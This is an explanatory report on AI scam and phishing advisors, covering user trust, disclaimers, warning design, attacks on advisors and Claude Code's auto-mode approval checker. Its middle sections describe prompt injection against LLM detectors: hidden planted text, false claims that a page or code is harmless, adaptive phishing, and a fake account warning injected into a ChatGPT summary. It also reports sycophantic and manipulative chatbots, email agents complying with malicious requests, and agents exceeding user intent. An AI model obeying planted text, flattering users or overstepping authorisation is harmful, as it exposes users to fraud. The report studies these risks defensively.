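Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern with phishing emails in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*. They varied whether people received feedback and whether they saw a description of a phishing detector's reliability. Feedback brought both people's behaviour and their reported trust closer to the detector's real performance. The description raised only their reported trust.

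### Learning from stated confidence

Users can learn more from an advisor that states its confidence, because they can compare each number with the outcome. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether 200 people could learn to correct for an AI whose confidence was misleading. On each of 50 trials, the AI gave an answer about which colour was more common in a brief animation of moving dots, along with its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately saw the correct answer. The colours were equally common, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

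| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to discount an overconfident AI almost as well as they learned to read a standard one. The reversed confidence scale was much harder, and 44% of the people who saw it never learned to use it well. Conditions for learning were very good in all these cases, because the AI's confidence differed so much between correct and incorrect answers that an ideal observer could have told them apart 97% of the time.

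Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that also shows why missing feedback matters. Let *c* be the AI's stated confidence and *v* the user's estimate of the chance that it is right. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The model assumes that:

log-odds(*v*) = *b* + *w* × log-odds(*c*)

Here *b* is the user's baseline trust and *w* is their sensitivity to the AI's confidence. When the user sees the outcome, *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The user then adjusts both quantities in proportion to their surprise, *g* − *v*:

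new *b* = *b* + *α*(*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + *α*(*g* − *v*) × log-odds(*c*)

The learning rate *α* controls the size of the adjustment. The full model uses different rates for *b* and *w*, and for right and wrong answers. Participants started with an average *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69, so a typical user would treat a stated 90% as an 89% chance of being right. If that answer is wrong and *α* is 0.18, the user would treat the next stated 90% as a 76% chance.

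In this model, if a chatbot is 90% confident a message is safe but the user deletes it anyway, they never learn *g* and their trust stays the same. If they instead act on the message and it is a scam, but they don't notice the theft, they will probably count the verdict as correct. Their estimate then rises from 89% to 90%, when it should have fallen to 76%.

Prompt feedback doesn't guarantee steady judgment either. The doctors in the study by Srinivasan and Thomason learned the correct diagnosis after every case, yet their reliance still rose and fell with their trust. The researchers tried to compensate by having the assistant give reasons against its recommendation when trust was high and reasons for it when trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% in tests with doctors and lay people. The method depended on users rating their trust after every case, because the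 researchers couldn't estimate trust well enough from behaviour alone.

### What disclaimers change

Developers can rarely tell users whether each verdict is correct, so many add a disclaimer instead. Jones and colleagues told their participants to think critically because the advisor "may not always be correct". Every participant saw this disclaimer, so the experiments can't measure its effect, but it didn't stop people from following an advisor that was always wrong.

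In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked 186 fourth-year medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. The students then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. Half of them also saw a prominent notice with the words "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

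The trial offers only weak evidence that disclaimers fail, because the students were already reluctant to follow the advice. Their average weight of advice was 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice, so the notice had little reliance left to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from the notice halving the odds that a student changed their diagnosis to it more than doubling them. Kiyak and colleagues had deliberately made the cases ambiguous, so a student who switched wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The notice may have prompted some thought. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% with the notice and 51% without it explained why they disagreed, though that difference was borderline.

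A much larger trial tested more specific labels. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that flatters and agrees with its users. They had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some people saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation:

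- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A notice that the chatbot is AI and may agree with and validate users "even when you are wrong".
- The same notice, with a further statement that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two labels about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But neither significantly changed how strongly people believed they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

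The contrast between opinion and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The two flattery labels reduced people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 reduction in perceived objectivity. The confidence intervals included reductions as large as 0.19 and 0.20, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect they cared about, so the trial can't rule out a useful effect on that belief. It provides stronger evidence against a useful effect on making amends, at least for the longest label, where the interval excludes an improvement of more than 0.09.

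Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why a label might change opinions without changing behaviour. People judge the chatbot deliberately, but flattery may influence them by making them feel understood. The labels didn't reduce that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it flatters them. A safety advisor could have a similar problem when someone hopes an investment offer is genuine and asks the chatbot to confirm it.

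Blanchard and colleagues doubt that disclaimers give companies much legal protection, although disclaimers are cheap and companies may hope that they limit liability. In a 2024 case, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The reviewers also point out that a company's marketing can undo its disclaimer, because advertising a tool as reliable encourages people to treat its answers as already checked.

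### Scepticism, checking and reliance

The mixed results make more sense when researchers separate the steps between seeing a disclaimer and making a decision. Blanchard and colleagues define scepticism as recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source, which may reveal an error. Reliance is letting the answer affect the decision. Someone can doubt an answer and follow it anyway, or reject it without checking.

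Suppose 100 people each get a wrong "safe" verdict. Forty have doubts, and 20 of those check. Twelve find the error and stop, while everyone else goes ahead. A study that recorded only the final decisions would report 88 cases of over-reliance, although they have three different causes:

| What happened | People | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Never doubted the verdict | 60 | A reason to doubt this type of verdict |
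| Had doubts but didn't check | 20 | A quicker way to check |
| Checked but missed the error | 8 | A better source to check against |

A disclaimer is mainly meant to help people who would not otherwise doubt the advice. Even if it makes them sceptical, some won't check the advice, and some who do will miss the error. Few of the studies in the review measured scepticism directly, so when a disclaimer fails, it is often unclear whether it raised no doubts or raised doubts that people had no easy way to resolve.

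One experiment in the review, by Spearing and colleagues, distinguished general trust in AI from the influence of specific misinformation. People who learned about AI's weaknesses as a source trusted it less, but AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before.

People can also come to doubt good advice along with bad. In another experiment covered by the review, Bo and colleagues gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic and estimation problems. They tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions, but they generally didn't help people distinguish good advice from bad. In some groups, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the model or wrongly rejecting its advice.

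### Telling users where the advisor fails

An overall accuracy figure tells users more than a disclaimer does, but it can hide a large difference between warnings and "safe" verdicts, as in the earlier base-rate example. Accuracy can also vary with the type of message. Here is an invented example with 1,000 "safe" verdicts:

| Type of message | "Safe" verdicts | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
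| Delivery notices | 600 | 6 | 99% |
| Emails from shops | 300 | 9 | 97% |
| Requests for money from a known contact | 100 | 35 | 65% |
| All messages | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

The developer could truthfully advertise that 95% of "safe" verdicts are correct. But 70% of the errors occur in the 10% of messages that seem to come from someone the user knows, where a scammer may have taken over the contact's account.

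Suppose each scam costs the victim $200, and a phone call that always reveals the truth takes $12 worth of time. A user who applies the overall figure to every message sees a 5% chance of losing $200, which is an expected loss of $10, and decides the $12 call isn't worthwhile.

| What users do | Cost of calls | Losses to scams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the overall figure and never call | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
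| Read a general disclaimer and call about a random quarter | $3,000 | $7,500 | $10,500 |
| Use the figures by type and call only about requests for money | $1,200 | $3,000 | $4,200 |
| Call about every message | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |

In this example, the disclaimer makes people more careful but leaves them slightly worse off, because most of their calls are about messages that were very likely safe. Giving people the figures by type cuts the total cost by more than half, even though the advisor does not improve.

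In a review, Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people notice its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. The reviewers call such descriptions promising but the evidence limited. None of the studies they reviewed compared riskier and safer types of content within the same experiment, so it isn't clear how well people would shift their checking between the two.

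Specific information also takes more work for the developer to provide. Measuring accuracy by type requires enough cases of each type with known answers, and the figures can go out of date when the underlying model changes. Users also need to be able to recognise the types. "Less accurate on requests for money from people you know" is easy to apply, but most people can't use "less accurate on unfamiliar attack patterns".

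Expressed uncertainty avoids some of these problems because it comes with each verdict, so users don't have to remember a list of weaknesses. Blanchard and colleagues note that when Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's accuracy. The participants in *Learning to Trust* could correct for a misleading scale by themselves, but only because they saw the outcome every time. Users of a safety advisor usually don't, so its developer has to make the numbers accurate before anyone sees them.

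Developers could also supply some of the missing experience. Hogarth and colleagues recommend creating kind learning environments, for example with simulations that let people see many outcomes in a short time. A safety advisor could show new users old messages, along with its verdict on each and what each turned out to be.

The choice of examples would matter a great deal. If 5% of the advisor's "safe" verdicts are wrong, 36% of users who see 20 random ones will see no errors and may trust the advisor too much. If users instead saw ten random requests for money from the example above, only about 1% would see no errors. Users shown these requests would also need to see some delivery notices, or they might conclude that the advisor is wrong about a third of the time on all messages.

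## Attacks aimed at the advisor

An advisor's error rates usually come from a fixed set of test items, but a scammer can keep changing a message until it passes. Anyone can paste a draft scam into a public chatbot, read the verdict and reword the draft. Suppose an advisor misses 5% of scam messages, and a scammer tries 50 versions of one message. If each version has a separate 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The real chance is probably lower, because the versions have a lot in common. But if one does pass, the scammer can send only that version, and the advisor will miss almost every copy, even though its miss rate on the test items is still 5%.

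Scammers can weaken a language model's scam detection with small edits to a message, such as using synonyms, reordering sentences or adding harmless words (*Scam Shield*, 2025). They can also write text meant for the AI itself.

### Planted text on phishing pages

A language model receives its developer's instructions and the page it is examining as one stream of text. It can therefore mistake part of the page for an instruction, or accept a false claim in the text about the page itself. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by planting text in material an AI reads to change what the AI does or concludes. The model may also read parts of a page that visitors never notice, so what looks to the victim like an ordinary login form can contain a message for the advisor.

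Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, tested how planted text affects phishing detection by language models, using 25 real phishing pages that imitated well-known brands. Four models identified every page as phishing before any text was planted. They then made nine altered versions of each page, each with text planted in a different way, and ran the models on all 225 with three sets of instructions. The simple set only asked whether the site was phishing, the detailed set explained what to inspect, and the third was part of a defence the researchers had built. They measured false alarms separately, on 250 legitimate but little-known websites.

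| Model | Failed to flag: simple | Failed to flag: detailed | Failed to flag: defence | False alarms: simple | False alarms: defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 20.9% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2% | 43.6% | 25.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 62.2% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.1% | 45.3% | 20.4% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

All four models date from 2025. The pages were easy, and every model had already got them right, so the planted text alone caused the failures.

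A failure in this table is any result other than "phishing", including a refusal or an answer in a format the software can't read. The effect on the user depends on the product. If a browser opens the page whenever the check returns nothing usable, a refusal has the same effect as a "safe" verdict. If the browser instead tells the user that it couldn't check the page, the attacker gains much less.

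In a separate test on mock login pages, the most effective planted text gave the page a false but innocent purpose. Hidden text generally worked better than visible text or text in images. Models that read images well were more exposed to text in images, so an improvement that helps an advisor recognise a fake page can also let it read more of the attacker's planted text.

### The defence and its cost

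The defence has three parts. The first tells the model to treat everything on the page as evidence about the page and never as an instruction. It also puts the page's content between markers the attacker can't predict, so the attacker can't plant text that fakes the end of the page. The second part looks up the brand the page seems to represent and gives the model a list of that brand's real domains. The third part checks that the model's answer has the required form, repairs small faults and treats large ones as possible signs of manipulation.

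The first part covers false claims as well as commands. Some other defences look only for commands, and *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that these miss planted false claims. Such claims don't always work, however. The paper cites an experiment by Thornton in which false claims that code had already passed an audit didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

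For GPT-5, the defence added almost no false alarms and lengthened each check by about three seconds. For Gemma 3, the lightest of the four models, it raised the false alarm rate from 6.5% to 25.2%, so some of Gemma's apparent resistance to attack probably came from a greater tendency to flag any site. A browser that flagged a quarter of harmless sites would be unusable, however few attacks it missed. Llama 4 raised few false alarms but failed on nearly half the altered pages.

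Even the 8.9% for GPT-5 may be too favourable. On 2,000 mock pages, the defence had cut GPT-5's failures to 0.3%, a much better result than on real pages. Koide and colleagues also fixed the planted text in advance, whereas a determined attacker would adjust it after each failure. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, argues that developers cannot solve prompt injection once and then move on.

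### Newer models and attacks that adapt

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested an attacker that learns from each attempt. The attacker sent persuasive emails that contained no planted commands. One model wrote the emails by following a set of instructions, and another repeatedly edited those instructions. The system kept an edit only if it made the target perform worse and the emails still seemed realistic.

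Six email agents, AI systems that read messages and act on them for a user, caught every phishing email from older public collections. Against phishing emails adapted to the agents, Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi-K2.5, Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 did much worse, while the performance of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed comparatively little. In a test of nine agents, four detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45% of the malicious requests.

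The detection figures somewhat understate how well the agents did. An agent got credit only for reporting, archiving, ignoring or unsubscribing from an email, so one that replied with a sensible question would count as having missed it. The compliance figures don't have this problem, because they cover only unsafe acts such as clicking a link or giving out information. The contrast with the older emails is the most useful result for anyone choosing an advisor, since a perfect score on familiar phishing did not predict which agents would resist adapted emails.

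*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested eight systems that decide whether content is safe, including GPT-6 Astra. An automated search that kept revising its attack succeeded on 11 of 50 harmful requests to a chatbot when GPT-6 Astra was the judge, and on 5 of 50 when the judge was Jev, a specialised system that returns probabilities instead of text. A difference of that size could be due to chance.

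Jev was much weaker on phishing. It detected 62% of phishing emails before any attack, but forged information attached to the emails made it miss 19% to 29% of the ones it had detected. At the upper end, it would catch about 44% of all the phishing emails. The same forgeries had never worked when Jev was screening chatbot requests. Li and colleagues suggest that a judge is easier to sway when no single rule settles the question. To identify phishing, for example, it has to weigh the sender, the links and the tone together. Specialised training didn't guarantee resistance, since one planted statement made Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged.

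### How the developer's instructions change the result

An email agent works under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from its developer that users normally can't see. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 models under 10 system prompts, on 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones. A language model wrote the emails, and the phishing emails contained real malicious links. None of them tried to address the AI.

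The table shows averages across the 11 models.

| Main instruction | Phishing emails missed | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance security and usefulness | 30% | 30% |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% |
| Put efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

The instructions affected one model, GPT-4o-mini, far more than the average. It missed fewer than 1% of phishing emails under the security instruction and 97% under the efficiency one. (GPT-4o-mini is now very old, and the study left out the most capable models of its time.)

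Some of the variation is the usual trade-off between missed threats and false alarms, but the efficiency instruction led to more of both than the minimal one. It seems to have impaired the models' judgment as well as making them more permissive. A company selling a fast, helpful email assistant could easily write such an instruction without thinking of it as a security decision.

Litvak then gave the models a more specific rule, which was to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain. With this rule, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate ones. But a scammer can satisfy the rule by using the same domain for both, and GPT-4o-mini caught only 30% of the 73 emails that did this. Across all the models, 43% of these emails were caught with the rule and 81% with minimal instructions. The models missed these emails because they followed the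 rule. When they explained why they had passed one, 98% of the longer explanations cited the matching domains.

The rule also did badly on legitimate emails that link to another company's site, such as video call invitations. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of 100 such emails. The low false-alarm rate in the main test depended on 98.4% of its legitimate emails having matching domains.

Another set of instructions let models block an email despite a match if something else looked wrong. This helped most models but often caused many false alarms. On the hardest emails, models still described unfamiliar domains as established businesses, based only on the name. Litvak concludes that an advisor probably needs outside facts, such as a domain's age or reports from other security services. The list of brand domains in Koide and colleagues' defence provides some of these facts, but it can't help when a scammer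 poses as a small supplier that isn't on the list.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Koide and colleagues searched for real phishing pages that tried to manipulate an AI detector and found no clear examples. Security companies have since reported several related attempts. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad-checking system in use.

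Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime, found phishing emails padded with hidden harmless text, including part of a shop's newsletter and a passage from a romance novel. The padding is meant to make the whole email seem innocent and contains no instructions. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, June 2026) describes a password-stealing campaign that addressed the AI scanner more directly. Sublime's product caught all the examples in both reports, but this is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed, because a company can't report attacks that nobody noticed.

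Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) began with a real script that contained thousands of lines assuring AI reviewers that it was harmless. The company then inserted similar assurances into 100 malicious scripts and had seven models judge them. Detection fell from 67.3% to 53.3% when the assurances made up a tiny part of the file, and rose to about 98–99% when they made up more than a quarter of it.

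The fall to 53.3% probably has more to do with file size than with deception. A few comments make up a tiny share of a file only when the file is large. Even with no assurances, the models caught just 17.6% of the malicious scripts in the largest size group, compared with 94% or more in the two smallest groups. Among files of similar size, adding 20 assurances changed detection by between −7 and +5 points. One model was clearly vulnerable, with detection falling from 90% to 67%, but for most models the volume of harmless code was a bigger problem than the false assurances.

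Attempts to manipulate all kinds of AI systems seem to be growing from a low base. Google searched an archive of the public web for such attempts and found mostly pranks, experiments and self-promotion. Malicious attempts grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

### Exploiting the user's trust

An attacker can also leave the verdict alone and interfere with how the user responds to it.

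| Attack | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Swaying the verdict with planted text | Real attempts, with no confirmed success in the reports above |
| Imitating the advisor's warnings | Demonstrated by researchers in ChatGPT |
| Provoking false alarms | Inferred, though researchers name it as a possible goal |
| Coaching victims to override warnings | Familiar from bank fraud, inferred for AI advisors |

Fake security warnings are an old phishing tactic, and they are more convincing when they appear in an AI advisor's reply. *ChatGPhish*, from the security company Permiso, demonstrated such an attack in May 2026. Permiso's researchers planted text in a web page and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT produced a real summary, followed by a false notice about a new device on the user's account and a link the researchers had chosen. Nothing in the reply showed that the notice came from the page. A user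 who has learned to heed the chatbot's real warnings may be more likely to click the link in a fake one.

An attacker could provoke false alarms to overwhelm the people who review them. Li and colleagues name this as a goal but didn't pursue it. Suppose a security team can review 100 alerts a day and normally gets 80, of which 8 are real threats. An attacker sends harmless messages that trigger 320 more. The team now has time for only a quarter of its 400 alerts. If it picks at random, it will find 2 of the 8 threats on average, even though the attacker didn't disguise any of the dangerous messages.

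The same method might work against an individual user, since false alarms make people less willing to obey later warnings. But the attacker would have to send that person several messages, and a user who gets many strange messages in a week might become more suspicious instead.

Scammers can coach victims to dismiss a warning before it appears. In bank-transfer fraud, a caller may tell the victim that the bank will question the payment and give an innocent reason why. A scammer could do the same with an AI advisor's warning. In the earlier base-rate example, a warning multiplied the odds of danger by 79. A coached victim expects the warning even if the request is genuine, so for them the multiplier is close to 1. The warning may even increase their trust in the caller, who predicted it.

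The scammer could also influence what the victim tells a chatbot. For example, the scammer could persuade the victim to leave out certain details of an investment. An advisor that sees only the victim's description would then judge the investment without those details.

### When a deceived advisor meets a trusting user

A deceived advisor harms the user only if the user then goes ahead. If *m* is the chance that the advisor is deceived about a dangerous item, and *s* is the chance that the user proceeds after a wrong "safe" verdict:

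P(advisor deceived and user proceeds) = *m* × *s*

Some users also proceed after a correct warning. If *k* is the chance of that, the total risk is:

P(user proceeds) = *ms* + (1 − *m*)*k*

In Bono's trial, analysts working alone missed about 18% of malicious emails. With the agent, they missed 12% of those it had correctly flagged and 46% of those it had wrongly cleared. The estimates below combine these rates with the GPT-5 results, on the assumptions that every failure to flag a page counts as a "safe" verdict and that people would respond to web pages as the analysts did to emails.

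| Situation | Advisor deceived | User proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| No advisor | – | 18% |
| Advisor, no attack | 0% | 12% |
| Advisor under attack, with defence | 8.9% | 15% |
| Advisor under attack, simple instructions | 52.0% | 30% |

On these figures, the advisor is worth having as long as attackers deceive it less than about 18% of the time. Under attack, the advisor with the defence still helps a little, but the one with simple instructions leaves people worse off than having no advisor. This comparison assumes that every phishing page contains planted text. If fewer than about a third do, even the undefended advisor helps.

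The value of *s* depends on how the attacker deceived the advisor. Hidden text that deceives the advisor doesn't make a clumsy fake page look better to a person, so a user who still looks at the page may notice what the advisor missed. But an email written well enough to persuade the advisor is likely to persuade the user too.

An invented case shows how reliance changes the attacker's incentives. A scammer sends a fake parcel notice to 100,000 people who all use the same advisor, and makes $100 from each person who pays. Among users who also check for themselves, 2% pay if the advisor warns them and 10% pay if it says "safe". Among users who rely on the verdict, only 0.5% pay after a warning, but 40% pay after a "safe" verdict.

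| Type of user | Victims if the advisor warns | Victims if it is deceived | Scammer's gain from deceiving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also checks | 2,000 | 10,000 | $800,000 |
| Relies on the verdict | 500 | 40,000 | $3,950,000 |

An attempt to deceive the advisor that has a 10% chance of success is worth up to $80,000 to the scammer when users also check for themselves, and up to $395,000 when they rely on the advisor's verdict. The scammer does this work once and can reuse the result on every recipient, whereas persuading people individually takes effort each time.

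Relying on the verdict is the better policy for these users only while the chance of deception is below about 4.8%. Above that, the extra losses from wrong "safe" verdicts outweigh the benefit of obeying more warnings. Greater reliance also gives scammers more reason to raise that chance, so an advisor's good record from when few people used it may overstate how far a much larger group can trust it.

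A shared advisor is also easier to correct. If the developer discovers the attack after 10,000 people have seen the message and corrects the verdict for the other 90,000, the number of victims among reliant users falls from 40,000 to 4,450. This depends on someone reporting the scam quickly, but victims often discover their losses late. The number would also fall to 4,450 if the same people were divided equally among ten advisors and the message worked on only one of them. That protection would probably be weaker in practice, because the planted text in the experiment by Koide and colleagues worked on all four models, each from a different company.

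## Choosing when to warn, block or decide for the user

When an AI advisor detects a possible danger in a message, website or command, its response can range from adding a note that the user is free to ignore to blocking the action altogether. A stronger response prevents more losses when the advisor is right but does more damage when it is wrong. The best response therefore depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm each kind of error would do, and whether the user has relevant information that the advisor lacks.

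### Six possible responses

| Response | Errors it reduces | Errors it adds | When the evidence favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | False alarms | Missed threats, and users who take silence for "safe" | Danger is very unlikely or the loss would be small |
| Annotate | Some risky actions by people who read the note | Misplaced trust in items without a note | The user can judge the item with a little help |
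| Interrupt | Risky actions by people who would overlook a note | Lost time and habituation | Warnings are rare and the user is about to act |
| Require a deliberate step | Hasty decisions | Harmless items that people abandon | The decision is rare and a mistake would be costly |
| Block with an override | Losses among people who don't read warnings | More harmless items that people abandon | Warnings are usually right, but the user may know more |
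| Block outright | Losses among people who would override | A loss for every false alarm | False alarms are very rare, or the harm is severe and irreversible |

Interruptions are harder to miss than notes, but they compete for attention with whatever the user is doing. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) describes a brain-imaging study in which people disregarded security messages much less often when they appeared at a quiet moment instead of in the middle of a task. An advisor can wait for a quiet moment to mention an old password, but it has to warn about a risky payment before the user makes it.

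A deliberate step is an action the user must take before continuing, such as clicking a link's real address. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which "attractors", which temporarily block a risky option, made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. But in the inbox experiments by Petelka and colleagues, steps like these also made people less likely to click harmless links.

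A block with an override, such as Chrome's certificate warning, lets users act on information the software doesn't have. An outright block removes that option, and people may switch off an advisor that often blocks things they want.

The earlier formula for deciding when to warn can be extended to compare all six responses. Let *p* be the probability that the item is dangerous, *D* the share of dangerous actions that the response stops, *H* the share of harmless actions it stops, and *f* its cost in the user's time:

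Expected cost = *f* + *p*(1 − *D*) × *C*_miss + (1 − *p*)*H* × *C*_false

In this invented example, a successful scam costs the user $500 and giving up something harmless costs $10.

| Response | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Cost in time | Cheapest when the chance of danger is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0% | 0% | $0 | Below 0.3% |
| Annotate | 30% | 5% | $0 | 0.3% to 1.1% |
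| Interrupt | 60% | 20% | $0.10 | 1.1% to 1.8% |
| Require a deliberate step | 75% | 30% | $0.50 | 1.8% to 3.5% |
| Block with an override | 90% | 60% | $0.20 | 3.5% to 7% |
| Block outright | 100% | 100% | $0 | Above 7% |

Blocking outright becomes the cheapest response once the chance of a scam reaches 7%. This cut-off is low because a scam costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm cost $100 instead of $10, the cut-off would rise to 44%. If users recognised more of the false alarms, so that a block with an override stopped only 20% of harmless actions, the original cut-off would rise from 7% to 13%. In practice, a developer would have to keep measuring these percentages, because people respond less to a warning as they get used to it.

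### Making people think before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function is a deliberate step that interrupts people who would otherwise accept advice quickly and pushes them to think about the decision themselves. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three forms of cognitive forcing with a simulated AI. The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The AI identified the main source of carbohydrate correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. With cognitive forcing, people had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see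 it.

The table shows how well people identified the main source of carbohydrate when the AI was wrong about it.

| Condition | Followed the AI's wrong answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| AI advice with cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three versions of cognitive forcing didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that asking for the user's own judgment first works better than a delay.

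Across all questions, people identified the main source 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing answered correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. Forcing probably made people reject some good advice as well as bad.

This experiment gives mixed evidence on whether people dislike cognitive forcing. People resisted wrong advice best in the versions they liked and trusted least, and they found the forcing versions more complex. But their average willingness to use the system often did not differ significantly with forcing (3.62 out of 5) and without it (3.78). The dislike was clearer among people who enjoy mentally demanding tasks, who also benefited most from forcing.

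### Tests with language models

Later experiments with language models also found that requiring more effort from users can reduce over-reliance, though not consistently. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo et al., 2024) tested advice that implied the answer without stating it. On logic questions from a law school admission test, this cut acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 37%. Acceptance of correct advice also fell, from 66% to 58%, but that drop was not statistically significant.

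If both changes are real, hiding the answer leads to more good decisions only when the advisor is right in fewer than about 70% of its disagreements with the user. Above that rate, the extra good advice users reject would outweigh the extra bad advice they resist.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a similar trade-off during conversations. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by praising the more expensive, lower-rated of two hotels. In some versions, a separate AI watched the conversation and warned people when it detected manipulation.

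| Version | Manipulative recommendations that people followed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss was significantly better than no warning. It didn't differ significantly from the warning that required a reply, so the experiment doesn't show that requiring a reply did harm, but it gives no reason to require one. The AI raised about four alarms per person on turns where the researchers had planned no manipulation. Having to reply to each one may have made people take the real warnings less seriously. The results cover only manipulative recommendations, so they don't show whether people also rejected more of the chatbot's good advice.

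The type of question users are asked can also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with deliberate errors. People accepted fewer of the faulty drafts after identifying the plan's assumptions than after considering what would happen if a step changed. Neither exercise was significantly better than no exercise, and people rated the less effective one as more helpful. An adjusted analysis in the paper ranks the two exercises in the opposite order on accuracy, perhaps because of a coding error, so the finding needs replication.

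Forcing users to pause may work best when the advisor does it selectively. Srinivasan and Thomason made people wait 10 seconds before deciding, but only when they had rated their trust in the AI above 8 out of 10. The pause reduced over-reliance on the AI for science questions. In a related test, reasons against the AI's answer helped more when people saw them only at moments of high trust than when they saw them every time.

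A scam-detection advisor could ask questions only about large payments to new recipients. Before giving a verdict, it might ask, "How did you first hear from this person?" Answering would make the user think about the relationship and might also give the advisor a fact that the message doesn't contain.

### Auto mode and routine decisions

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code takes most decisions away from the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, although some other configurations still started with manual approval.

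As Anthropic describes the original version, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since users can review and undo such edits with version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a second AI model, which compares each one with more than twenty rules. The rules cover four kinds of action:

- Destroying data or sending it to outsiders.
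- Weakening security, for example by turning off logging.
- Trusting unknown code or services, or searching for passwords the user never mentioned.
- Skipping reviews or changing things that belong to other people.

The check also depends on what the user authorised. For example, if the user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", the check blocks the agent from deleting branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only those on their own computer. To make the check harder to manipulate, it receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages.

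When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it stops. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, the check should never give approval, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

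The check runs a fast filter that flags anything doubtful, then a slower review of whatever was flagged. Anthropic tested the original version on 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

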